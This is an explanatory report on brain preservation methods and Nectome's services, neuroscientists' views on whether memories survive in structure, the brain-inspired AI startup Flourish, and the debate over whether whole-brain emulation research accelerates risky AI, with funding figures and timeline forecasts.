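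Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (*What are memories made of?*, 2025) write that ASC preserves the connectome and the shapes of non-neuronal cells, and they expect it to keep proteins, lipids and nucleic acids in place. ASC stops all activity and dissipates the electrical and chemical gradients across cell membranes.

| Method | Fixative | Cryoprotectant | Storage | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
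| Connectomics | Yes | No | Usually small pieces in resin | Imaging now |
| ASC | Yes | Yes | −135 °C | Imaging later |
| Nectome's version (2026) | Yes | Yes | About −30 °C | Imaging later, or unknown methods |
| Ordinary cryonics | No | Yes | −196 °C | Usually biological revival |

A 2026 study tested M22, a cryoprotectant used in cryonics, on unfixed brains. According to the abstract reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, rabbit brains showed no visible ice damage but shrank enough to obscure their anatomy. Samples from a human brain were dehydrated, though most cells and synapses were intact. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical reading of the study, notes that all the human samples came from one 73-year-old, whose brain had been damaged by lack of oxygen before preservation began.

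The one advantage of unfixed tissue is that it might work again. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Hirngewebe einfrieren* reports that vitrified slices of mouse brain sent electrical signals after several days in storage. Fixed tissue cannot do this, so aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) depends entirely on someone reading the brain's structure.

### The prizes for a rabbit and a pig

Kenneth Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving a whole mammalian brain with its connectome intact, in a form likely to last more than a century. In 2016, Song and Fahy's team won the small-mammal prize, which Newsweek reported as $26,735, for a rabbit brain. In March 2018, they won $80,000 for a pig brain.

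The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes how Hayworth examined the preserved pig brain. He watched the team warm the solid brain from −135 °C and cut it up, and saw no damage from ice. He then took stained sections away and imaged one roughly random spot in each of four with an electron microscope. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary connectomics samples, and the neurons' branches appeared traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of lipid inside some cells, which didn't seem to interfere with tracing.

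This is good evidence that ASC works under laboratory conditions, but the samples were tiny. The four sharpest image volumes add up to about 22,000 cubic micrometres, or 1/45,000 of a cubic millimetre. Images of several other regions looked similar, but a small area that the fixative never reached could have gone unnoticed. The century of storage is also inferred from how slowly chemical reactions proceed in glass at −135 °C.

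### How long after death

Human donors are harder to preserve than the prize animals because nobody may legally start the pumps before death. Once blood stops flowing, the cells lining the capillaries swell and clots form, blocking fixative. Max Harms, an AI researcher and long-standing supporter of cryonics, investigated the company that Song co-founded. He writes in *Nectome* that most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off after about 15 minutes, even with blood thinners.

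The first human test of ASC, in February 2018, began two and a half hours after an elderly woman's death. Song called her brain one of the best preserved ever but acknowledged that the delay had damaged it. In a later case, Song started 90 minutes after the death of a 46-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Some regions received no fixative, and Hayworth did not think images from even a well-preserved region could be traced. Song had once hoped for a two-hour window, long enough to work with ordinary hospices, but gave up that plan.

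Nectome's 2026 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, reports much better results in pigs preserved soon after cardiac arrest. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) says that the team could trace neurons in three dimensions if preservation began within about 14 minutes. The preprint also estimates that key molecules would degrade by only 0.1% in 6,000 years at −35 °C, a figure calculated from chemical stability. In the closest thing to a test of this estimate, Song kept half a rat's brain at 60 °C for 12 hours, which she considers equivalent to at least a week at room temperature. It looked nearly as good as the half she had kept cold.

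*Perfusion quality does not necessarily predict ultrastructural preservation after hyperosmotic brain perfusion* (Slaughter, Garrood and colleagues, 2026) describes three human brains and one dog brain perfused with a fixative containing dehydrating agents. Scans and visual inspection suggested that the fixative had spread well, but electron microscopy showed shrunken cell branches and distorted membranes. A preservation company would therefore need to examine samples from each client's brain with an electron microscope to know whether the procedure had worked.

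Soaking the brain avoids the problem of blocked vessels. In *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains*, researchers removed human and pig brains and left them in formalin for at least a month before adding cryoprotectant. A related preprint, *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, found that the cryoprotectant took about ten months to spread through a human brain, and that freezing too early left apparent ice damage. This method works for people who die unexpectedly, but the deepest tissue may decay before the fixative reaches it.

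### Whether structure holds memories

Preservation can save a person's memories only if stable physical structure stores them. Some of the best evidence that it does comes from surgery. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, yet patients keep their long-term memories. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a new memory when given during or shortly after training, but one experiment found no effect on recall when they were given six or more days later. Researchers have also made mice recall a particular memory by using light to reactivate neurons labelled during learning.

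*Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review by supporters of the practice, adds that roundworms remember what they learned before freezing. This would be direct evidence that memories can survive vitrification. But *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by one of the scientists who ran the worm experiment, says that nobody has independently replicated the result.

All this suggests that long-term memory doesn't need continuous activity. It doesn't show which structures hold a memory, or whether those structures remain readable after fixation. In the cold, the tiny spines that carry many synapses disappear from some neurons, then return in the same places on warming, so something else must record where they belong. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list other candidates for storing memories, including receptors at the synapse, ion channels, chemical changes to DNA and the material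 between cells. ASC may preserve many of these, but most of them can't be seen in the electron microscope images that won the prizes. Short-term memories probably depend on activity and would be lost.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They received 33 responses from researchers who study the physical basis of memory and 279 from people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference. About 71% of participants agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. But only 46% agreed that somebody could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the brain, and 32% disagreed.

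The survey then asked for probabilities, on the assumption that preservation had worked perfectly.

| What might be possible in theory | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from an ASC brain | 41% |
| Emulating the brain, with recordings only from other members of the species | 40% |
| Emulating the brain, with recordings from the same animal before death | 62% |

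The medians obscure deep disagreement. Answers to the question about decoding clustered around 10% and 75%, with few in between. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that the typical respondent gave a probability of 40%, which makes opinion sound more settled than it is. The first two medians are also suspiciously close, since an emulation would require far more information than decoding a few memories. Many participants may have given their general attitude towards the idea rather than two separate estimates.

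The memory specialists were less optimistic about decoding than the conference group (30% versus 50%), although the difference was not statistically significant. The median participant expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

Only about 8% of those invited took part, and two of the three authors work for organisations involved in preservation. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the number of enthusiasts who signed up to support preservation. The survey is good evidence that many neuroscientists take the idea seriously, but we can't tell from their estimates whether it would work.

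### Nectome from 2018 to 2026

Song and Michael McCanna founded Nectome around 2016 to offer ASC to people. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* made the company notorious in March 2018. Nectome planned to connect terminally ill patients to a heart-lung machine and pump the fixative into them while they were alive and under general anaesthesia. The company had consulted lawyers familiar with California's assisted-dying law and believed its service would be legal. Twenty-five people, including Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, had paid refundable $10,000 deposits to join a waiting list.

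Nectome received a $960,000 federal grant, and about a third of it went to Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, which hoped to combine ASC with expansion microscopy. Within weeks, MIT ended the contract, as Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reported. Nectome then tried to lower expectations. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* (2019), Song described the depositors as "early supporters" of research and said nobody had been promised anything.

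Nectome shrank to Song alone during the pandemic, and she spent years adapting the method to work after death. By March 2026 the company had a small team in the Portland area and was looking for a house where clients could die with their families nearby. The price was $250,000, though early buyers could pay as little as $20,000 until the end of April. Harms bought two places. He reported that Nectome had not yet performed the full procedure on a client, and he estimated a 75% chance that many early clients would lose significant parts of their brains while the team gained experience.

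### Assisted dying and the definition of death

With assisted dying, Nectome's staff know when a client will die and can have everything ready. Under Oregon's law, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and the patient must take the prescribed drugs without help. Staff would wait in the next room until a nurse practitioner declared death, then begin surgery.

This improves the timing but doesn't remove the conflict between the law and the quality of preservation. The patient can take hours to die after taking the drugs, and the brain may be short of oxygen for part of that time. Nectome's pigs were young and healthy, and as Harms understands it, they did not die this way. Starting the pumps before the heart stopped would preserve the brain better, but the fixative would then kill the patient.

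The definition of death is another difficulty. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* describes the two legal standards for death, which are the irreversible loss of all brain function and the halting of circulation and breathing. It also reports a Yale experiment that restored some cellular functions in pig brains hours after slaughter. The brains did not regain the coordinated electrical activity associated with consciousness, but the result shows that cells can survive after death is declared.

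Preservation has to start while the cells are still in good condition, when some function might still return. If the law required proof that no function could ever return, the wait would ruin the brain. The cryobiologist Brian Wowk has argued that declaring death when blood flow stops is a practical decision, not a strict biological boundary, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026).

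### Consent and the sale of an unproven service

Assisted-dying laws are meant to let dying people avoid suffering. A preservation service gives them another reason to use those laws. Someone who would otherwise have let the illness take its course could give up perhaps four months of life for a chance of revival. Hayworth, who supports preservation, warned in 2018 that Nectome could appear to be enticing people into suicide. He wanted the company to publish its protocol in a medical journal before selling anything, so that doctors and ethicists could discuss it.

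Clients also have to consent without knowing what will be done with their brains. Nectome plans to interview them about their wishes. They might agree to biological revival but refuse uploading, ask not to be among the first revived, or request cremation if the world becomes dangerous. These instructions help, but clients can't withdraw consent after death or foresee every use of a readable brain, such as extracting private memories without reviving the person. The rights of a revived emulation are also unsettled.

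The legal arrangement offers clients little protection. *Huge leap for brain preservation* (Prisco, 2026) reproduces a New Scientist report in which Nectome's chief scientist, Borys Wróbel, says clients would donate their brains and bodies for scientific research. Such a donation doesn't normally oblige the recipient to revive the donor. Nectome intends to transfer each body to a separate non-profit, which would have an endowment for storage and would have to last as long as the brain does.

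No customer can report that the service failed, so a seller can do well without a working product. In 2018 Song told MIT Technology Review that "Product-market fit is people believing that it works." Harms roughly estimates that Nectome needs about 11 clients a year at full price to break even. Another seller, Sparks Brain Preservation, lists chemical fixation for $45,000 in *Services*, with technicians who fly to funeral homes in the United States. After an unplanned death, they would often arrive long after the window that Nectome found in pigs had closed.

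Advocates reply that the clients are already dying and that burial or cremation offers no chance. Hayworth compares a dead brain to a computer that is switched off but still holds its data. Boyden thought in 2018 that preserving the brain's information might be very useful if companies were open about what they don't know. Doctors may be more sceptical than neuroscientists. Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* reports that more than 300 US physicians gave a median probability of 25.5% that preservation under the right conditions could retain enough information for revival. Zeleznikow-Johnston, who also led that survey, told epocrates that doctors who regularly sit with dying patients tend to be more receptive.

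The advocates' argument is reasonable for somebody who has already chosen assisted dying and can easily afford the fee. It is weaker if the service affects when a person dies or uses money the family needs. It also depends on buyers being given honest odds. The neuroscientists' 40% estimate is conditional on perfect preservation and doesn't account for whether anyone will store the brain safely or pay to emulate it. If good preservation, safe storage and somebody willing to pay for the emulation each had a 50% chance, a buyer's overall chance would fall from 40% to 5%.

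Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, makes a different objection, calling it arrogant to leave future generations responsible for the brains of rich people who wanted to live forever. Advocates can partly answer this with endowments that pay for storage, but an endowment does not oblige anyone to attempt a revival.

### What came from other research

Song and Fahy developed ASC to win a prize for preserving connectomes, but most of its parts came from research with other aims. Fixation through the blood vessels was already standard in animal research, and connectomics supplied the test of whether a neuron can be traced. Their company, 21st Century Medicine, studied the cold storage of organs for transplant, which also depends on cryoprotectants that prevent ice.

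Brain banks, which collect donated brains to study disease, provide experience in preserving brains after real human deaths. *Perfusion fixation in brain banking*, a systematic review, reports that they usually soak brains in fixative and describes this as a significant barrier to preserving tissue well. Their research can also help preserve molecular information. Technology Networks' *Keeping Brains Cool Could Transform Neuroscience Research* reports that gene activity in fresh human brain tissue changed within six hours at room temperature but not at 4 °C. Faster cooling would therefore help both Alzheimer's researchers and people who hope for emulation, although it would not reopen blocked blood vessels.

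## Flourish: studying the brain to build AI

Flourish is a startup that plans to study brain tissue to build AI that needs little power and keeps learning. By June 2026 it had reportedly raised $500 million, more than three times what the NIH planned to spend over five years on BRAIN CONNECTS. Its stated goal is better AI, so anything it contributes to emulation will be incidental. Some critics of emulation worry about the reverse, that research meant to copy people will end up making AI more powerful.

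### Founders and investors

Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create the Internet Explorer browser, founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Reardon previously co-founded CTRL-Labs, which Meta bought in 2019 and whose technology lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company is valued at $2.5 billion and that about a fifth of the money came from Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Other investors include Lux Capital, Alphabet's investment arm GV and the healthcare fund Catalio.

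Bezos committed $50 million after reading a two-page document by Williams, although parts of the proposal were vague, according to WIRED Japan's *ジェフ・ベゾスが出資、「知能のアルゴリズム」を探す大胆な挑戦*. He later nearly doubled the sum and told Reardon he would have given more if asked.

Several of the investors already knew the founders. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) noted that Reardon is a venture partner at Lux, and both Lux and GV had backed CTRL-Labs. Simplify's *Flourish AI* lists a third co-founder, Joshua Vogelstein of Johns Hopkins University, who is a venture partner at Catalio, the fund his brother Jacob launched. Their investment is therefore weak evidence that independent experts have judged the science sound, though the investors may have good reason to trust the founders.

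### What Flourish has promised

The company plans to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that run through the layers of the cortex and may act as units of information processing. It hopes to find what one of its neuroscientists calls the brain's "core algorithm", and expects a breakthrough within five years. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* describes the intended product as a new AI architecture, the mathematical structure that determines how a model learns and reasons. Flourish does not plan to make its own chips, but it is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor that could run its model.

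In the nearer term, Flourish wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. Today's large language models do most of their learning before release, whereas people keep learning. The company is also working on a memory system that should reduce the training data a model needs.

i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* gives the power target as 20 to 50 watts. Flourish says that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information. If a brain uses 20 watts, the card uses about 600, so the target would mean a 12- to 30-fold reduction. But a brain and a graphics card do different work. A fair test would measure how much energy each system needs to complete the same task equally well.

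Reardon argues that nobody should have to read every book ever written more than 20 times to learn English, since a baby learns it from hearing about 200,000 words. That figure looks far too low, because 200,000 words is only about 22 hours of speech at 150 words a minute. His general point still holds, because children hear much less language than a large language model is trained on.

These are all plans and claims. Flourish does not appear to have published a model, a dataset or an energy measurement, and later coverage has mostly repeated what the founders said in June.

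The approach has at least one precedent in MICrONS, which IARPA funded to improve learning algorithms. The project produced an excellent map of a cubic millimetre of cortex, but its main published findings concern biology. A map of how neurons were connected when the animal died doesn't show how those connections change, which is what a learning algorithm describes.

Flourish's work could still help emulation by producing more maps of cortex and better tools for making them. But the company doesn't need a whole brain, or the details that distinguish one individual from another. It also has no obligation to publish its data.

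### The case against emulation research

Flourish serves as a warning in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay from 2026. Its author thinks a completed human emulation would probably be worth its risks, because a person running as software could become more intelligent and might then prevent a catastrophe from other AI. The objection is to what researchers would produce on the way there. The argument has four premises:

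1. Researchers cannot emulate a whole human brain without first making partial brain emulations.
2. Some partial emulations will contain algorithms that make human brains intelligent.
3. AI developers will take these algorithms and use them to build more powerful systems.
4. A complete emulation is so much harder to reach that most projects will stop partway.

The author concludes that solving 5% to 95% of the problems would be "quite bad", but solving nearly all of them would be great.

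The conclusion also depends on the assumption that faster progress in AI is harmful. The author believes that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of thinking, would most likely wipe out humanity. Someone who expects AI to be beneficial could accept all four premises and still welcome the research.

Suppose a project has a probability p of completing an emulation in time to matter, the benefit of doing so is B, and its partial results do harm H. The partial results come first whether or not the project succeeds, so it is worthwhile only if

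p × B > H.

With a 5% chance of success, the benefit would have to be more than 20 times the harm. The author expects the chance of success to be small and the harm to be large, but gives no measured value for either.

### Partial emulations come first

The first premise is hard to deny. Anyone who can copy a whole brain could presumably have copied a small piece of cortex earlier. The field has in fact advanced through partial models, such as that of the fly's feeding circuit.

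The premise is easy to accept partly because the author defines a partial brain emulation very broadly. The term covers an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and even the tools and knowledge for making one. Most things that fit this definition may be useless to an AI developer.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He would rather ask what a particular result makes possible than whether it counts as a partial emulation. The author replied that a finished emulation would have human abilities, so some earlier step must have made those abilities possible in a computer, even if nobody can say in advance which step.

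The author considers it implausible that a secret project of that size and length could keep its partial results from leaking until the emulation was complete. Secrecy would also cover only a small part of the necessary work, because emulation depends heavily on public research by other laboratories.

### Whether a copy reveals the algorithm

Byrnes and the essay's author agree that the ability to learn would make a partial emulation dangerous. Byrnes points out that large language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so a copy of what a brain knows would add little. He worries about copying how a brain works out something new. Similarly, the author thinks a human emulation that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

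By this standard, most models built so far are harmless because their synapses never change. Emulators could try to stay safe by leaving out learning, but the author argues that learning makes an emulation both valuable and worth taking.

A possible defence of emulation is that researchers could copy a brain without understanding it. A commenter on the essay notes that developers can already inspect every activation inside a large language model, but this has not given them a theory of intelligence. A brain copied neuron by neuron might be just as hard to understand.

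AI developers may not need a theory of how the brain works. If somebody emulated a mouse's cortex, a company could enlarge the model and train it with ordinary machine learning. Nobody knows whether that would work, but developers often improve systems they don't fully understand.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could build an emulation without understanding how the brain works. He compares it to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor, which is so slow that even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time this way. The comparison is a good argument against copying a brain molecule by molecule. It is less convincing against simpler models, since the Fudan team has already run a human-sized network of point neurons, though slowly. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much detail an emulation needs, which is still unresolved.

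Researchers could test the second premise by building a learning rule or wiring pattern from the cortex into an AI system. They would train it alongside a version with the biological part scrambled, using the same data and computing power. If the biological version repeatedly learned faster, that part would be useful to AI developers. Without the scrambled version, nobody could tell whether the biology helped or training alone produced the result, as it may have when a worm's nervous system "walked" in a fly's body.

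### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The historical record gives the third premise little support. A 2026 analysis, whose author worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, sorted 20 major advances in deep learning by how much neuroscience contributed to them.

| Influence | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | Neural networks (1958); convolutional networks for images (1989) |
| Weak | 5 | Temporal-difference learning (1988); attention (2014) |
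| None | 13 | Backpropagation (1986); transformers (2017) |

Even some apparent successes are debatable. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics. Neuroscientists found a matching dopamine signal in 1997, nearly a decade after Richard Sutton developed the algorithm. Convolutional networks apply the same connection weights at every point in an image, which brains are not known to do.

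The essay accepts that little has passed from neuroscience to AI, and explains that neuroscience has not yet understood enough of the brain to offer much worth taking. That could be true, in which case the record so far doesn't show what would happen if a project came close to a full emulation. But the best evidence for the essay's premise would then arrive only when the supposed damage was already under way.

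Another commenter calls the leak unimportant because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without drawing on brain research. The author replies that this objection undermines the reason for emulating anyone. An emulated person could rescue humanity from AI only with some decisive ability that AI lacks, and then a partial emulation with that ability would also be worth taking.

### How $100 million becomes one day

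The same analysis estimates how much a $100 million investment in emulation research would speed up AI. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the investment's share of one year's spending on relevant neuroscience, then converts the result into days:

acceleration = share of AI progress × share of spending × 365 days.

The number of years until AGI cancels out, because if AGI is further away, neuroscience has more time to contribute, but the $100 million is a smaller share of the total spending over that time.

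| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate of 3% comes partly from the list of advances and partly from comparing budgets. The analysis puts AI research spending at $100–200 billion a year and spending on computation-relevant neuroscience at $2–4 billion. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of spending, AI companies would be making a serious mistake by not funding more of it. The analysis treats 3% as an average and zero as the most likely value.

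For the second row, the analysis assumes $1–2 billion a year for relevant neuroscience, half the amount in its budget comparison. This inconsistency doesn't matter much, since spending $4 billion would reduce the central estimate to 0.3 days and spending $0.5 billion would raise it to 2.2 days.

The analysis also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience makes a single discovery that speeds up AI by five years, which averages out to 10% of AI progress. At the central level of spending, $100 million buys 0.7% of a decade's neuroscience, and so about a 1 in 700 chance of causing that discovery. The expected acceleration is still only 2.6 days, but someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone may care more about the small chance of losing five years than about the average.

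The estimate's weakest assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to help AI than an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. The essay's author thinks emulation research is more dangerous than ordinary neuroscience because it deliberately pursues the mechanisms of human intelligence. Flourish is looking for a usable algorithm even more directly. At the estimate's central values, its $500 million would speed up AI by about four days. If each dollar were ten times as effective as average at advancing AI, the figure would be about 38 days.

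These are rough guesses multiplied together, so they can't show that the risk is negligible. But given these guesses, a critic who expects serious harm has to explain why emulation research would be hundreds of times as useful to AI as neuroscience has been on average, or why a rare breakthrough should dominate the decision.

### Filling the gaps with machine learning

The final premise, that a complete human emulation is much harder than a partial one, fits all the earlier cases, starting with the worm.

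*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that an emulation must reproduce human values as well as human abilities. The argument that an emulation is safe enough to run depends on it being a person and therefore starting out with a person's motives. A mind that lacked some feature of the brain might think well and still not care about other people. The essay admits that its examples of such defects are fanciful.

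Researchers who can't measure a mechanism may train a model to fill the gap. The author argues that this weakens the safety case, because finding a part that works is much easier than finding the part the brain uses. As with the two-neuron example, several internal mechanisms can produce the same output. The author imagines an emulation that behaves exactly like a human for 30 seconds, then slowly drifts away because its learning rules, which no human has, change its connections. Such a project would also have shown AI developers how to combine brain mechanisms with machine learning.

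Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules is more constrained. They cite Holler and colleagues (2021), who found that a synapse's size predicts its strength in mouse cortex. But according to the essay, strength is only one property, and an emulation would also need the changes in gene activity and cell shape that happen over minutes, hours and days.

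This is a fair criticism of the plan as it stands, but not every use of machine learning makes an emulation less human. Software that traces axons, for example, adds nothing to the mind being copied. In the simulated zebrafish, a wiring diagram kept the trained program close to the real mechanism. The criticism applies best to parts trained only to perform well, such as the walking controllers in Eon's fly. Experimenters can check a fitted neuron by stimulating the real one, but they have no comparable test of whether an emulated person would keep the same values for ten years.

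One commenter suggests reducing this risk by emulating a fly, then a mouse and then a small primate, and checking each emulation against the living animal. That would probably catch many errors before anyone emulated a human. It does not address the worry about AI developers, who could start from the mouse emulation while the emulators were still working on the primate.

### Byrnes's case for connectomics

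In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argues that maps of the brain's wiring could reduce the existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. He agrees with the essay that a project to emulate a complete human would probably produce something dangerous first. But he thinks mapping the brain is different, because the two kinds of brain circuit he distinguishes matter in different ways.

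In his view, the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would like to copy. He hopes nobody works it out soon. Other areas, such as the hypothalamus, contain what he calls the "Steering Subsystem", which produces innate drives like hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. He wants to understand those drives so that engineers could give an AI similar reasons to treat people well.

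This matters because anyone who trains an AI by reinforcement learning must choose what to reward. Byrnes argues that companies can build very capable systems without learning which rewards would make them kind. Finding those rewards will therefore take deliberate work, which adds little to capability.

He describes the Steering Subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons and says specialists characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it would not reveal what each one does.

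He thinks a whole-brain map would reveal little about learning in the cortex that smaller studies could not. Biologists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the MICrONS map and atlases of gene expression. A connectome also shows the brain's wiring at only one moment.

The essay's author is unconvinced, because an emulation project would map the cortex along with everything else, and because funders have often failed to tell safety research from research that mainly made AI more capable. The author compares them to used-car buyers who can't recognise the good cars and should shop elsewhere. Byrnes calls this an overreaction and says funders have to judge each proposal on its merits.

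Byrnes's distinction is useful because it would let a funder support maps of the hypothalamus without paying for more work on cortical learning. Flourish is studying the part of the brain he hopes will stay mysterious, so the distinction is no defence of the company. But it gives some reason to doubt that Flourish will succeed. If more maps of the cortex reveal little about how it learns, buying electron microscopes may be an inefficient way to find the algorithm.

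### Bostrom's warning and the hope for safer AI

Nick Bostrom expressed a similar fear in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a profile of whole-brain emulation by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that data collected for emulation could teach people enough neuroscience to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying any particular person. Bostrom considers this kind of AI less safe than others. The profile also gives reasons to prefer a full emulation, which people might find easier to understand and which would probably begin with human motives. But it adds that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that life as software could change them.

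Others hope that brain data will make AI safer. Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist who debated brain models with Bing Brunton, is among the researchers who have argued for this use of neuroscience. A review of Byrnes's post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI might study an emulation to infer what humans value, even if running the emulation as a person were impractical.

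There is little evidence so far that any of this works. Language models already learn much about human values from text, and researchers can ask living people what they want. Brain data would have to provide something these sources don't. A direct test would be to train two AI systems the same way, except that one also learns from brain measurements, and compare how they behave in situations new to both. Byrnes himself warns that many researchers believe their work makes AI safer when it mainly makes AI more capable. Proponents of using brain data could make the same mistake.

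### What Flourish changes in the argument

Before companies like Flourish existed, critics of emulation had to imagine who would turn a partial brain emulation into AI. Flourish has $500 million, neuroscientists on its staff and a commercial reason to look for brain algorithms it can use. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* names a second group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and a similar amount of money. The existence of these groups makes the third premise more believable, although they may not find any brain algorithms that work.

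Flourish also reduces the extra harm an emulation project could do. If the company is going to study cortical learning anyway, an emulation project's data on the same circuits would do less to speed up the discovery of the brain's algorithms. The author allows that if Flourish or a rival had already found the most powerful of these algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI, an emulation project would have little left to reveal and might be worth rushing. Until then, the author doesn't accept that other people doing the same work is an excuse.

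The company's deadline of about 2031 provides a test of the second premise. The premise will look much stronger if by then the company has a system that learns new tasks without forgetting old ones, runs on 50 watts or less, and loses its advantage when engineers remove the parts taken from cortex. If the system kept its advantage without those parts, that would suggest the engineers had simply built a better AI. Failure to meet the deadline would be harder to interpret, because the company might have studied the wrong tissue or run out of money.

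Success might do little to advance whole-brain emulation. A company that found a profitable algorithm in a few cortical columns could stop there, with a valuable partial emulation, the outcome the essay's author fears most.

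## Funding, timing and the order in which the parts arrive

Flourish's reported $500 million is about what the world spends on basic neuroscience in a year, if an estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* is right. Direct funding for brain emulation is far smaller, in the low tens of millions of dollars a year according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*.

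| Field | Estimated spending per year |
|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Low tens of millions |
| Basic neuroscience | $0.5 billion (summary sheet) |
| Neuroscience relevant to computation | $2–4 billion (memo) |
| All neuroscience, mostly on disease | About $30 billion (memo) |
| AI research and development | $100–200 billion (memo) |

If emulation gets $20 million a year, AI research gets 5,000 to 10,000 times as much. The second and third rows differ so widely in part because basic neuroscience has no agreed definition.

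Emulation depends on budgets that its supporters do not control. In The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), many neuroscientists expressed deep anxiety about US funding cuts.

### What the funders leave out

Each funder pays for the part it can use. A medical model such as the one the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute is planning would be useful if it predicted how patients respond, even with the wrong internal workings. Biologists who study one circuit need that circuit proofread, and an AI company needs an algorithm. None of them has much reason to fund a test of whether a whole-brain model works the way the brain does.

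The test is expensive because it needs activity, wiring, molecular data and responses to stimulation from the same animal, and then from several more animals to show how much individuals differ. The zebrafish project behind ZAPBench has come closest to collecting all of this. Schons writes that its matched recordings and images have cost more than $10 million since 2019 and taken hundreds of rounds of trial and error.

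Collecting the data to test an emulation model costs about a hundred times as much as designing the test. In the summary sheet's list of possible projects, benchmarks for emulation models start at about $100,000, while recording and scanning 5 to 20 individual insects starts at about $10 million.

Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that focused research organisations could do this work. These are usually non-profit teams that spend a fixed number of years building one tool or dataset for others to use. Rodriques and Marblestone set out the model in a 2020 proposal, which *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites. A focused research organisation can employ engineers for years on repetitive work that doesn't suit university laboratories, where students need their own publications, or start-ups, which eventually have to sell something.

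E11 Bio, which develops the protein barcodes, is already organised this way, but it works on mapping, which biologists also want. An organisation devoted to validation would still need a donor who cared whether the emulation was faithful.

### Forecasts for the first human emulation

The most explicit forecast is more than a decade old. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing dates at random from assumed ranges. In each one, emulation arrives with the last of three parts:

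T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The necessary level of detail is probably close to electrophysiology, level 5 on Fiala's scale.
- A project can spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computing.
- Large-scale research on scanning starts within 30 years of 2014 and takes about another ten, give or take ten.
- The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
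- The problem has a solution.

Among the model's futures in which emulation arrives, 2.4% have it before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. In 20% of all futures, computers never become powerful enough, so the overall probability of emulation before 2064 is about 40%. Doubts about whether emulation is possible would lower it further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 2064 probability as 50%, without the condition that emulation arrives, and wrongly attributes it to the 2008 roadmap.

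Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses. When he used different historical data on computing, the median shifted only slightly, to 2059, but the share of futures without enough computing rose to 51%.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, a mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human.

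He also assumes in his human budget that mapping will become much cheaper. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

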